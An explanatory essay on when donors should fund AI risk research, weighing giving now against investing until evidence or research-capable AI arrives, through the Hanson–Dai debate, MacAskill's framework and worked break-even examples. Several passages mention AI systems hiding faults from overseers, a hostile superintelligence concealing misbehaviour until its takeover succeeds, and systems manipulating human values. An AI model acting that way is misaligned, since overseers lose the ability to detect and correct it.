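# When to fund AI risk research: give now, or wait for better systems and evidence

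## What the donor is choosing between

AI risk research is meant to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Technical researchers try to find out why AI systems behave as they do and how to make them safe, while policy researchers work on the laws, standards and agreements that bind the companies and governments building these systems.

A donor who wants to fund AI risk research can give now or wait. In five years, researchers may have better systems to study and a clearer idea of what goes wrong with them, and money left in the stock market will probably have grown. But the research is only useful if it arrives before the catastrophe it could prevent, or before companies and governments make the decisions it could inform.

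### What the money buys and who gives it

Grants for AI risk research mostly pay for salaries, computing, training and policy work. Salaries keep researchers working on the problem, and computing lets them run experiments on AI models. Training programmes turn newcomers into researchers, so the resulting research may start years after the grant. Policy grants pay people to draft proposals and brief officials, often on a legislative schedule that donors don't control.

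A few grants by Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate, give an idea of scale. They include about $2.2 million to the Alignment Research Center for general support, $1.1 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1 million to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that studies cooperation in AI. The grants are listed in *Founders Pledge Inc*, a profile on Kindora, a website that aggregates data on foundations.

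Small donors give from their income, and their gifts are too small to change what the whole field can do. Some use pooled funds, whose managers pick the grantees. One such fund granted $1.67 million to ten organisations in 2025 for work on AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025*.

Large foundations are in a different position, because their spending can change what the next dollar achieves. In *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill gave the example of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. At the time, it had potential assets of $11 billion and gave away over $200 million a year, so it was still saving most of its wealth.

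Other donors own shares in AI companies, as founders, employees or investors. The Founders Pledge press page lists two articles from August 2026 on such donors, one in Fortune on a "new wave of philanthropists" and one in the Financial Times on fortunes from AI. For these donors, waiting usually means keeping the shares, so their wealth may well grow along with the danger they worry about.

### What waiting can mean

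The simplest way to wait is to hold cash, which earns little and loses value to inflation. Investing to give means keeping the money in shares, bonds or an index fund to donate a larger sum later. A donor can also put the money in a donor-advised fund, an account that commits it to charity now and lets her choose when to recommend grants.

MacAskill uses the donor-advised fund to answer two common arguments for giving now. Tax systems tend to favour people who give as they earn, but a contribution to the fund brings the tax relief straight away. People who mean to give later may spend the money on themselves instead, but the fund prevents this because it can pay only registered charities. The economist Eva Vivalt prefers this arrangement to holding on to the money, partly because a gift now encourages other people to give (*Eva Vivalt on Give Later*, 2019).

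American donor-advised funds held almost $150 billion, according to a 2020 count cited in Trammell (2024), *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*. Founders Pledge added investment options to its own donor-advised fund in 2025, so that members' money can grow while they think about grants. But none of this money helps AI risk research until it is granted.

Donors can also borrow money to give more now than they have. MacAskill points out that if the arguments for early giving are strong, they may also be arguments for doing this. Most people find the idea strange, and he suspects that this is partly because of status quo bias.

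### Where the question came from

The argument over timing began among donors who were mostly thinking about global poverty. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Give now or give later?* (2011), saw no clear answer and favoured giving a set share of income each year. He wrote that savings earn interest, but the good a gift does may "earn interest" too, since people who escape poverty can help others. Paul Christiano, in *Giving now vs. later* (2013), replied that a good deed compounds quickly only for a while. Its effects then spread through the economy and grow no faster than the economy does, so a donor should hurry only if the initial boost from giving is shrinking faster than the gap between market returns and growth, which he put at 1 to 2% a year. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If More Now, Less Later* (2013), held that positive interest rates are enough to favour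 waiting as long as future need is as great as present need. In *The best reason to give later* (2013), Christiano argued that donors would soon be able to identify much better opportunities, provided that somebody kept funding the work that finds them. Julia Wise, in *Giving now vs. later: a summary* (2013), collected the reasons on both sides. By the end of that year Karnofsky, writing in GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations* (2013), also tended to think that later opportunities would be better. But Hanson and Christiano had both made exceptions to their case for waiting. Hanson allowed that it makes sense to give now in "an unusual time of great need or danger", and Christiano named research on the impacts of AI as one of two plausible cases for spending early, because a surprising transition might come relatively soon.

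The economist Philip Trammell later took the case for waiting much further with patient philanthropy, which means investing for decades or centuries until money can do unusual good. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) illustrate it in the podcast interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* with $1,000 that grows at 5% a year to $17 million after 200 years. Most of that growth would come too late for a donor who expects the decisive period for AI within a decade or two.

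### The break-even rule

A short calculation brings most of these arguments together. Suppose that a dollar given to AI risk research today does one unit of good. The donor could instead invest it for T years at a yearly return of r, after inflation, and she would then have (1+r)^T dollars. Let q be the chance that money can still help at that point, and let g be the good that a dollar does then, if it can still help, relative to a dollar now. The expected good from waiting is the product of the three, so waiting beats giving now if

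(1+r)^T × q × g > 1.

If a dollar earns 5% a year for five years, it grows to about $1.28. If there is a 60% chance that the money can still help by then, multiplying by 0.6 leaves about $0.77. g must therefore exceed about 1.31, so a dollar in five years must do at least 31% more good than a dollar today. If the money instead grows tenfold over the same five years, a return of about 58% a year, the same calculation gives $6, and g need only exceed about 0.17. Waiting would then be better even if each later dollar did only a fifth as much good as a dollar now.

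The number q is a discount for the chance of being too late. It depends mainly on the donor's AI timelines, which are her probabilities for when some stated level of AI will arrive. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. But q differs from the chance that AGI has yet to arrive, because some spending might still help afterwards, and other spending is too late years before, since a research project or a training programme takes time to produce anything. A commenter on the forum post *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don't give now* (2019) described how a donor who waits could run out of time even if AI progress is fairly gradual. If the economy doubles over four years and then starts to double every year, an investor may end up with twice the money and only a year or two in which to spend it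 on safety.

A q of 60% over five years is the same as losing about 9.7% of the money's expected usefulness every year. If later dollars do as much good as present ones, the investment has to return about 10.8% a year to make up for this loss. At the same yearly rate of loss, q falls below 5% after 30 years. The money would have grown 4.3 times at 5% interest, but a later dollar would still have to do about five times as much good as a dollar today for waiting to match giving now.

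The value of g depends on tractability and diminishing returns. Tractability is how much progress on a problem an extra unit of money or work produces, and it may rise as researchers get better tools and real systems to examine. Diminishing returns lower g when a field has more money, because donors fund the best projects first and each extra dollar spent on the same thing in the same period does less good. So g depends on how much everyone else will spend in year T. For a large foundation, it also depends on the foundation's own plans, since the foundation may run out of good projects if it spends in one year a sum that would do great good over ten.

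A donor who applies the rule by multiplying her average guesses will get the wrong answer, because return, remaining time and usefulness are likely to move together. This matters most for donors who hold AI shares. Imagine two equally likely futures. In one, AI advances fast, investments grow tenfold in five years and there is only a 10% chance that the money can still help. In the other, investments grow at 5% a year and the money can certainly still help. Average growth over the five years is then 5.6 and the average chance is 55%, which multiply to 3.1 and make waiting look far better than it is. The tenfold gain comes in the future where the money is unlikely to help. Working out each future separately and then averaging gives 1.14, so waiting is better only if g is above 0.88, rather than the 0.32 implied by multiplying the averages.

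The main positions on timing differ over these three quantities. People who would wait for evidence expect g to be well above 1. People who would invest until AI systems can do the research themselves expect a high return, and also a high g because each dollar would then buy far more work. People who would fund the research now think that q is low, or that early spending keeps g down by making later work possible. People who would spread their giving over the years emphasize diminishing returns, which make it wasteful to spend everything in any single year.

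### MacAskill's general framework

MacAskill's paper, written for donors to any cause, lists considerations and sorts them into minor and major. It contains no break-even formula, but he hoped that later work would supply a quantitative model. The minor considerations are tax, weakness of will, the general growth of charitable giving, the donor's own interest in having savings, and the risk that some catastrophe makes the money worthless. For that last risk, he cites the 0.1% annual risk of human extinction used in the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change.

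At 0.1% a year, being too late is a minor worry, because q stays above 99% for the first ten years. The 9.7% a year in the example above is nearly a hundred times as large. A donor to AI risk research who accepts a rate anywhere near that has to move being too late from the bottom of MacAskill's list to the top.

MacAskill's major considerations are mostly about g. The best opportunities change over time, and he guesses that on balance they get worse, because a richer world solves its cheapest problems first. Smallpox eradication cost about $27 per life saved, and later campaigns against polio and measles have been harder and more expensive. This pattern probably doesn't apply to AI, where the problem grows with the technology, and MacAskill says that some problems get worse as the world gets richer. His point about other donors applies better to AI. If people who share your values are going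 to put much more money into a cause, diminishing returns are a reason to give before they do.

Knowledge mostly favours waiting, since donors rarely get worse at picking projects and nearly all of them benefit from new evidence without funding it. The exception is evidence that won't exist unless somebody funds the research. It is harder to say whether changes in values favour waiting. MacAskill would trust his future self if his values changed through careful reflection, but he would be suspicious if he grew richer and then concluded that the rich owe little to anyone. The second case is value drift, a change in a donor's aims that leads her to give less than she had planned, or to give to other things. He also considers special ties to people alive today, which favour giving now, and gifts that recruit further donors, which can grow faster than any investment.

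Donors can score six items from 1 (give now) to 7 (give later), and a total of 24 means indifference. MacAskill warns against relying on the total, since splitting one item into three would triple its weight. He also thinks it plausible that the growth of the money matters least. Thirty years at 5% multiplies a donation by only 4.3, whereas saving a life costs about $3,500 through bednets and about $7 million through American government spending. This assumes ordinary returns. For a donor who expects AI shares to rise tenfold in a few years, growth could matter as much as any other item.

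One strategy in the paper, which MacAskill calls "watch then pounce", is to invest, look out for an exceptional opportunity, and fund it fully when it appears. The donor does not have to set a date for giving in advance. The advantage is option value, the value of keeping a choice open. In his example, the best project today is worth 1, and each year there is a 10% chance that a project worth 2 appears. In any year when none does, the best available project loses a fifth of its value. After seven years, the chance that the better project has appeared is 52%, so waiting for it is worth 1.04, slightly more than giving now, even though ordinary opportunities have been getting worse.

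The example leaves out investment growth and any chance of being too late. With the 9.7% yearly loss included, the value of waiting for the better project never reaches 1, however long the donor watches. If the money also grows at 5% a year, waiting is again the better choice, but only for a donor prepared to watch for about ten years. By then, the chance that the money can still help has fallen to 36%.

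## The case for waiting until systems and evidence exist

The main reason to delay funding AI risk research is that researchers can't yet study the systems that worry them most. Nobody knows how those systems will be designed, so early research may address a problem that never comes up. Once those systems or ones much like them exist, researchers can run them, see what goes wrong and test fixes. A dollar should then buy more progress than it does now, which puts g above 1 in the break-even rule.

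This argument is about tractability. A donor can believe that AI is the greatest threat of the century and still expect most of the useful work to come later.

### Hanson's argument

Robin Hanson argued in 2013 that donors should usually save. He applied the idea to AI in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. Hanson expects AI to become a large part of the world and to deserve a good deal of effort when it does, but he thinks "probably now isn't the right time". He argues that people will know more later and will have more resources if they save, so anyone who wants to spend early has to show that AI is an exception.

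Hanson thinks that most of the eventual effort will go into fixing actual faults, which is very hard to do without a concrete system. Engineers who design a nuclear plant do study accidents that have never happened, but they work from a particular plan and ask what would follow if a certain pipe burst or strut broke. They couldn't do this with an abstract idea of a power plant. Hanson sees some use in thinking more generally about what might go wrong with AI, but he thinks 100 people are probably enough for that, and ten might be.

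Some other people AI Impacts interviewed wanted to spend early on field-building, recruiting and training researchers so that a body of knowledge exists when the problem becomes pressing. Hanson compares this to people in the year 1000 building a field to study nuclear war. If a field takes a certain time to build, he thinks people should start about that long before they need it, not ten times earlier.

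The strength of this example depends on how soon human-level AI arrives. Hanson thought it was at least a century away, and most forecasters now expect it far sooner. If a field takes 15 years to build, a donor who expects human-level AI in 150 years doesn't need to fund field-building yet, but by Hanson's own rule, one who expects it in 15 years should start today.

Hanson also expects plenty of warning. He thinks most problems with AI will be like car crashes, which are frequent and small, so engineers can wait for real ones and learn from them. The exception is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "foom" scenario, in which a single AI system becomes so powerful so quickly that nobody can do anything about it once the process has begun. Hanson accepts that early work would be right in that case. If AGI could arrive in one jump at any time, with an average wait of 200 years, the chance of it arriving next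 year would be half a per cent, which he considers high enough to act on. But if progress consists of many small steps, people can see roughly how far they have come.

Hanson's evidence for small steps comes from the history of innovation. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and in every academic field the few most cited papers receive only a small part of all citations. The citation evidence is indirect, since citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not what a machine can do. He says he would change his mind if a better architecture (the overall plan of an AI system) made a system 10 or 100 times better rather than 10% better, because one team could then suddenly pull far ahead of the rest.

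In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson describes a taxi firm that uses AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. He writes that controlling a system has usually depended on knowing in detail how it does its job, and that money invested now will pay for far more analysis once people have that knowledge. He is puzzled that many experts reject foom and still want to work on AI risk right away. *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* replies that Paul Christiano and others expect gradual progress and still worry about AI systems seizing power. This is a reason to take the danger seriously, but a donor who expects a gradual takeover could still save her money until the first signs of one.

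A better objection is that the taxi firm's problem is easy to see. In an exchange on the forum LessWrong, listed under *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, Hanson said that businesses track their revenue closely and would quickly notice if customers were leaving. The other commenter did not expect a hostile superintelligence to behave badly enough to hurt a company's revenue before its takeover had succeeded. If AI systems can hide the faults that matter most, waiting for visible failures won't provide the evidence. Researchers would need funding to look for it.

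Hanson also fears that nobody will believe space enthusiasts when the right moment comes, because they have been announcing the age of space colonization for 50 years. The same could happen with AI if the public hears too many early warnings. But this is mostly a reason to avoid publicity. Hanson says the problem would be much smaller with 100 experts and without the 100,000 fans, and a grant to a laboratory need not attract fans.

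### Dai's reply on urgency

Earlier in 2019, the computer engineer Wei Dai had replied to a blog post in which Hanson wrote that foom was still the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk now. Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* gives four reasons, none of which requires foom, to work urgently on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

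Dai argues that property rights may not protect people from AI systems far more capable than they are, even if no single system is in charge. Alignment also probably makes a system more expensive to design and run, so if the first human-level systems lack it, aligned competitors may never catch up. Dai expects AI's control of the economy to grow, perhaps slowly by the standards of machines but too fast for people to solve the problem in time. Finally, superintelligent systems may follow soon after human-level ones and could use propaganda or clever arguments to change what people believe and value.

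The point about competitors is the most useful one for a donor because it identifies a moment after which a donation achieves less. Hanson allows for such moments in principle, saying that the reasons for waiting have to be weighed against any "especially early choice point". The choice of design for the first human-level systems could be one.

Hanson replied in the comments, "Solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted." If a big push can follow the first signs of trouble, it makes sense to save up for it. He added that even fast change is no reason to hurry, as long as the warning comes early enough and people can move resources quickly.

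Other commenters doubted that safety research can be rushed like this. One observed that some sciences have received a thousand times more resources without advancing a thousand times faster. Another compared alignment to the discovery of general relativity, arguing that 50 mediocre physicists couldn't have replaced Einstein and that 50 Einsteins wouldn't have finished 50 times sooner.

A third commenter guessed that in software, output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. If research works the same way, ten people working for ten years produce five times as much as 100 people working for one year, although both groups cost 100 years of salary. But the same commenter described a case in which Hanson would be right. Suppose the solution is a single breakthrough that a small team could make, and each team has an independent 1% chance of making it in any year.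 Then the chance that at least one team succeeds is 63%, whether 100 teams work for one year or ten teams work for ten years. So a donor's view of timing should depend on the work she wants to fund, because many teams can search for faults in a finished system at once, but a theory that builds on earlier theory takes years, however much money there is.

Dai thought some of the necessary work would be slow whatever design AI turns out to have. Even if AGI were a century away, that work might take the whole century, because the safest approaches seem to require answers to hard philosophical problems. Dai called it "pretty hopeless" to start only after a clear ten-year warning. Hanson doubted that the philosophy would help much and expected progress to come from "concrete variations" on real systems. Dai asked why philosophical work couldn't complement that.

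Neither of them could show who was right, but Dai's argument that the research needs decades is a reason to fund it early only if AGI is decades away. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai later wrote that people probably can't solve some of the problems with AI without a long pause in its development, perhaps of several decades. One example is the welfare of AI systems, which may depend on understanding consciousness. If a problem takes 50 years to solve and AGI is 15 years away, research money comes too late whether a donor gives it now or in five years, and she would do better to fund efforts to delay AGI.

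The two also disagreed about whether resources can be saved for later. Dai pointed out that having researchers do other work this year doesn't make more of them available later. A funder can save money, but Dai expected that once the warning signs were clearer, there would be plenty of funding and too few qualified people to spend it on, so the saved money would achieve little. Hanson answered that the question of timing only arises if resources can be moved to a later date. Dai's argument weakens the case for saving, but it also gives little support for giving in 2019, because Dai thought talent was already scarcer than money. It mostly favours paying to train people, since that takes years.

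### How much warning is enough

Hanson asked for a good argument that AGI was coming soon. Dai admitted to knowing of none but quoted Christiano, who gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and a 35% chance within 20. Hanson called these numbers "crazy extreme" and offered to bet against them.

But even Christiano's numbers alone don't justify giving now over waiting. Suppose that money can help until human labour is obsolete. After 20 years at 5% a year, a dollar has grown to $2.65 and has a 65% chance of still being able to help, so investing it is worth about as much as giving $1.70 now. To prefer giving now, a donor in 2019 needed some further reason, such as Dai's view that later money would be plentiful, or that the research can't be rushed. A donor who expects human labour to become obsolete much sooner may not need a further reason.

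Dai thought people could reject foom and still judge that the right warning signs had already appeared. Hanson distrusted such judgments because researchers usually call for more funding for their own area. Dai replied that Christiano could probably earn more in other work and was spending his own money on other people's alignment research.

Another commenter in the thread thought that today's donors should concentrate on foom even if it is no more likely than gradual progress. Gradual progress would produce visible evidence that might bring in ten times as much money, so other people will pay for work on that scenario later. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, this reasoning holds as long as foom has more than about a 9% chance. But it assumes that early work on foom is useful. Researchers have the least to study beforehand in a foom scenario, so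 Hanson's doubts about abstract research apply most strongly to it.

Gradual progress may not leave much time either. Hanson commented on LessWrong that even if AI is a few decades away, spending money on it now must be more useful than investing the money until concrete problems appear. He asked the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo why anyone should work ahead of time on the future Kokotajlo had described in a story about the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo replied with a scenario in which chatbots become agents that can plan and persuade by around 2027, and a coalition of AI systems controls the long-term future well before 2030. If that is right, a donor who waits for concrete problems will have a few years at most to respond, and will need to have already found people who can start at once.

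Hanson (2023) expects a slower transition. Responding in *AI risk, again* to the alarm that followed ChatGPT's release, he predicted from past trends that the next great economic transition would take roughly a decade, which he thought would give people plenty of time to notice alignment problems with ordinary testing. He added, in a passage reposted as *While I've written on this many times before*, that the new chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared, which he described as self-improving, broadly capable agents with hidden intentions. AI agents have since moved closer to that description, so a donor who accepted his argument in 2023 has reason to reconsider it.

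There will always be better evidence next year, so a donor who waits for it needs to decide in advance what would make her start giving. A commenter on Dai's post asked whether people should begin to worry only when they see a superhuman AI trying to take over the world. In the 2019 interview, Hanson suggested that experts keep a list of hard problems, judge how close AI is to solving each one, and tell everyone else when it is time to build the field.

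### The comparison with global health

The case for waiting is much weaker for global health charities than for AI risk research, because researchers still have far more to learn about AI. They have already tested bednets and many other health interventions, so a donor who waits five years will probably learn little that changes her mind. The best opportunities also shrink as other donors fund them and poor countries grow richer. If the cost of saving a life rises by 5% a year after inflation, money invested at the same rate will save no more lives later than it would now.

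The difference in learning is real but not absolute, as Karnofsky's 2013 hopes for later opportunities suggest. The other half of the contrast is weaker, because opportunities in AI risk research can shrink too. Jackson Wagner described both effects in a comment on *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025). Wagner expected that once AI is transforming the economy, people will see more clearly what is important and tractable, but a donor's money may make less of a difference because everyone else will also have realized that AI is a big deal.

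AI risk research also has diminishing returns within each year, and they may well be steeper than in global health. A charity can buy more bednets at about the same price, but a small research field can't double its number of experienced researchers in a year. If the good done each year rises with the square root of the money spent, a foundation that spends $10 million a year for ten years does about three times as much good as one that saves the money and spends $100 million in the tenth year. Leaving investment growth aside, waiting would match steady giving only if better evidence made research more than three times as productive. A small donor has this problem only if most other donors are waiting for the same evidence.

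The prospect of AGI also affects when donors should give to global health. A biologist with the username ScienceMon works on lung disease, has pledged to give to charity, and has no plans to work on AI safety. If superintelligence arrives soon, the biologist won't be around to help anyone in 2040 if it goes horribly, and nobody will badly need the help if it goes wonderfully. Both possibilities favour giving to global health now.

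Caleb Maresca replied that there are outcomes in between. AI could replace most human labour and make capital more valuable, leaving billions out of work and without savings. A donor who had invested would then have more to give when many people needed it. Tristan Cook thought capital was more likely to be useless after AGI, and favoured giving sooner. Wagner agreed with Cook, because Maresca's scenario is only one of many and money can do more while people can still influence events.

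AGI can also affect which global health programmes are best. A programme that improves a child's education may bring benefits for decades, whereas pain relief works at once. Suppose a programme does one unit of good a year for 20 years, and each year there is a 9.7% chance of AGI arriving and making the remaining benefits irrelevant, either because everyone is dead or because nobody needs the help any more. The programme's expected value falls from 20 units to about 9, so a gift that does 10 units of good immediately would be better.

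So short timelines give donors to both causes a reason to hurry. But unlike a donor to the other cause, a donor to AI risk research can learn which research to fund by waiting, and this may make up for some of the risk of being too late. How much that knowledge is worth depends on where the evidence comes from.

### What the evidence is worth

Suppose a donor has $1 million and two research projects to choose between, each built on a different guess about how future AI systems will work. The guesses are equally likely to be right. The project built on the right guess does 10 units of good per $1 million, and the other does none. If she gives now, she can fund one project and get either 10 units or nothing, or she can split the money evenly and get 5 units for certain. The expected value is 5 units in both cases.

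Suppose free evidence will show her which project is right, but there is a 30% chance it will come too late for the money to help. Waiting then gives her a 70% chance of 10 units, an expected value of 7. Giving now is worth 5, so the option value is 2 units. If the chance of being too late is 50%, waiting is also worth 5.

Waiting makes sense only if the evidence is reliable enough to guide her and could change her decision. If it points to the right project only four times out of five, waiting is worth 5.6, and she should give now once the chance of being too late is above 37.5%. If she would fund the same project whatever she learned, the evidence has no value.

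In this version of the example, her learning is passive because the evidence arrives whether or not she spends anything. The result changes completely when learning is active, meaning that the evidence exists only because someone has paid for the work.

Suppose nobody will find out which project is right until someone spends $0.1 million on a trial of one of them. If the donor just waits, she will still have to guess, and there is still a 30% chance that she will be too late, so the expected value is 3.5 units, which is worse than giving everything away today. If she pays for the trial now, that money has an even chance of going to the right project, which is worth 0.5 units on average. She then has $0.9 million left for the project the trial supports and a 70% chance of being in time, which is worth 6.3 units and brings the total to 6.8.

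| Chance of being too late | Give everything now | Wait for free evidence | Wait when nobody runs a trial | Pay for a trial, then give the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 30% | 5 | 7 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

The trial doesn't have to be cheap. Even if it took half of her money, the expected value would be 6 when the chance of being too late is 30%. It matters more whether the result will apply to later systems, which is why Hanson's doubts about early research are relevant here. If there is only a 50% chance that the result of a $0.1 million trial on today's systems applies to future ones, the expected value falls from 6.8 to about 5.2. That is barely better than giving everything now, but much better than waiting for evidence that nobody is producing.

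### Who pays for the evidence

Donors can learn some things about AI just by waiting. Companies build more capable systems to make money, so donors will get to see those systems without paying for them. If a product fails in public, everyone can learn from the failure. Hanson's taxi firm would find out about its scheduling problem without help from philanthropists.

But a more capable system doesn't come with an explanation of how to make it safe. Researchers have to design tests for faults the system might hide and try out alignment methods to find out which work. Dai raised this in the exchange with Hanson, saying that the right time to start depends partly on how much tools and understanding will improve "without us working specifically" to improve them. A donor who expects research to be much easier in five years should therefore ask who will do the work in the meantime.

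A small donor may be able to rely on other donors and the companies themselves to pay for the trial. If they do, she gets the result for nothing, and waiting is worth 7 units again. But every donor can reason like this. Ten donors with $1 million each, all facing the choice in the example with no diminishing returns, would achieve 35 units between them if they all waited for somebody else to run the trial. If one of them spent $0.1 million on it, that donor would achieve 6.8 units and the other nine 7 each, for a total of 69.8, about twice as much.

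Hanson told AI Impacts that the right number of people working on a problem is never zero, because nobody can judge whether it is time to start without thinking about the problem seriously. But the dozen or hundred people he has in mind would mainly be watching for the right time to start. If the evidence has to come from experiments on real systems, someone also has to pay for those experiments, which could cost much more than employing a few people to keep watch.

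## The case for investing now and spending when AI can do the research

Hanson argued for waiting because researchers would know more later. Other people who favour waiting also expect to have far more money by then, and to spend it on AI systems that can do the research themselves. If they are right, a donor could accept quite a large chance of being too late.

### The 2019 argument

The forum post *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don't give now* set out an early version of this argument. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to something far more powerful. The post used "slow" in Christiano's sense, meaning that economic growth speeds up for several years first.

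The argument has three premises: AGI, if it arrives, will come through a slow takeoff; publicly traded companies will lead the research; and a large part of the gains will go to their shareholders. If so, anyone who owns those shares will earn outsized returns on the way to AGI. The post concludes that donors should invest now and give a larger sum later. The exception is donors who think a fast takeoff is more likely, who should probably give to alignment organisations now or train as alignment researchers.

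The first premise has held so far, since AI has improved over many releases and no company has gone from ordinary software to AGI in one step. The second has held only in part. The post named the laboratories of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and IBM, and treated OpenAI as a complication because nobody knew who would control the benefits of its work. OpenAI and Anthropic then became two of the leading developers as private companies, so most donors could invest in them only through companies that had bought stakes, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The post also named no chip makers, although Nvidia became one of the best-known AI investments.

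Shareholders have gained, which fits the third and fourth premises. But both premises are mainly about the years just before and after AGI, which nobody can check yet. Commenters pointed out that governments might nationalize the companies or that money might be worth much less once AI can meet most material needs.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without further premises, and a commenter listed three. The donor must use the money better than other shareholders would. Her investments must grow faster than the cost of doing good. And share prices must not already reflect what AI will do. The commenter thought the first was probably true, the second probably false and the third definitely false. In February 2021, the post's author added a note saying that the gains would be usable enough to make up for the delay, but gave no argument for this.

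### MacAskill's version

MacAskill made a much more ambitious case in a podcast conversation with Tom Davidson, his colleague at Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for rapid AI progress. Their subject was the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress that would follow once AI systems do most AI research themselves. The summary of the episode, Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, describes it as an informal talk about early-stage research. The episode, dated 30 July 2026, has a more exact title in Forethought's *Follow our research*, which lists it as *Should Large Donors Save for the Intelligence Explosion?*

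The case for waiting is that a philanthropist who takes seriously the prospect of AI that can do research should expect her investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times. On this view, donors can still spend usefully after AGI arrives, and most philanthropic money should go out during the period of explosive growth rather than before it. By then, AI workers will have removed the shortage of good people that makes charities hard to expand, and donors who adapt quickly will find some extremely cost-effective opportunities.

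About a week later, Carol N (2026) replied for Manifund, a charity that runs a platform for funding projects, in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. In a draft Manifund had seen, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, but Manifund thinks the figure should be more like 30–50%. A foundation with $10 billion would give $500 million by then on MacAskill's estimate and $3–5 billion on Manifund's. Either way, it would give some money now and keep at least half for the 2030s.

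### Returns, and what other donors earn

Investment growth would matter far more with returns of 10 to 100 times than it did in MacAskill's 2019 paper, which assumed ordinary returns. If the money grows tenfold and there is a 50% chance it can still help, waiting is better when a later dollar would do more than a fifth as much good as a dollar today. With hundredfold growth, the threshold falls to a fiftieth.

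Growth on this scale is possible only if the stock market has failed to anticipate it, and MacAskill and Davidson think it has. A commenter on Manifund's article objected that anyone who can find such returns so easily should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street. Manifund answered that Anthropic, Nvidia and some specialised AI funds had been obvious choices for people who believed in AGI, and that a donor could far outperform the S&P 500 without finding anything better than these. The commenter owned as many AI investments as possible but still objected to treating the future returns on them as known.

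Nvidia's early shareholders became rich, but that doesn't show that anyone who buys at today's price will too. Uncertainty about returns weakens the case for waiting but doesn't defeat it. If a donor expects fivefold growth rather than tenfold, a dollar spent later has to do more than one-fifth as much good as a dollar spent today, which may still be easy.

Manifund's main objection to waiting would apply even if the returns were certain. The people most likely to fund this work later are already heavily invested in AI, many through Anthropic or OpenAI shares they can't easily sell, so their wealth will grow along with that of a donor who waits. Manifund imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all funding. If she waits for her money to grow tenfold, she'll have $10 billion, but the $100 billion a year that others are preparing to give will also have grown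 tenfold, to $1 trillion. Her share falls from 50% to about 1%. If a donor's impact is proportional to her share of the funding, waiting reduces her impact by 98%.

A commenter on the 2019 post had made nearly the same point. An investor who foresees an AI boom may end up with a larger share of the world economy, but probably a much smaller share of the money spent on influencing AI.

In Manifund's example, the donor's share of the total falls to about 1% because other donors arrive with $100 billion. It would be about 1% even if nobody's investments grew, since she would have $1 billion beside their $100 billion. Growth still matters, because she can't get ahead of other AI investors by earning the same return, and she'll fall far behind them if she holds cash.

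Manifund doesn't explain where the $100 billion comes from, but it matches the top of Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropy. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, reports the estimate but wouldn't "bet the farm" on it, given how the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, has turned out. If that is Manifund's source, the $100 billion covers every cause, whereas a donor with $1 billion can provide half of all funding only in a small field such as AI risk. After tenfold growth, the donor has $10 billion, which is about 9% of the total if others give $100 billion to AI risk, but half if they give a tenth of that.

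The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the year's giving. This means that all the giving in a year does a fixed amount of good, however much is given and whatever it can buy. But MacAskill's main argument is that money will achieve far more during the intelligence explosion. In Manifund's example, waiting breaks even if all the money given in the later year does about 50 times as much good in total as all the money given this year. If only a tenth of the new money goes to AI risk, that multiple falls to about five and a half.

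So the objection works against anyone who treats a tenfold return as a tenfold increase in influence. It doesn't show that giving now is better, because a donor who thinks the explosion is the most important period in history could accept a factor of five, or even 50.

Crowding also affects the choice of investment. Commenters on the 2019 post discussed mission hedging, which means buying assets that return the most in futures where the donor most needs money. Suppose an index fund doubles whatever happens, while an AI share quadruples if there is an AI boom and otherwise becomes worthless. If a boom has a 50% chance, both investments double on average. But if each dollar spent does 3 units of good in a boom and 1 unit otherwise, a dollar invested in the AI share does an average of 6 units of good, compared with 4 for the index fund. If a boom makes so many other donors rich that each dollar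 spent then does only half a unit, the AI share averages 1 unit and the index fund 1.5. A donor who finds Manifund's objection convincing therefore has a reason to hold fewer AI shares, even if she decides to wait.

### Whether AGI is a deadline

The claim that AGI is not a hard deadline may matter more than the size of the returns. In the earlier example with two equally likely futures, waiting was worth 1.14 times as much as giving now, assuming tenfold growth and a 10% chance of being able to help in the fast future. Raising growth in the fast future to twentyfold makes waiting worth 1.64 times as much as giving now. Keeping growth at tenfold but raising the chance of being able to help to 50% makes it worth 3.14 times as much.

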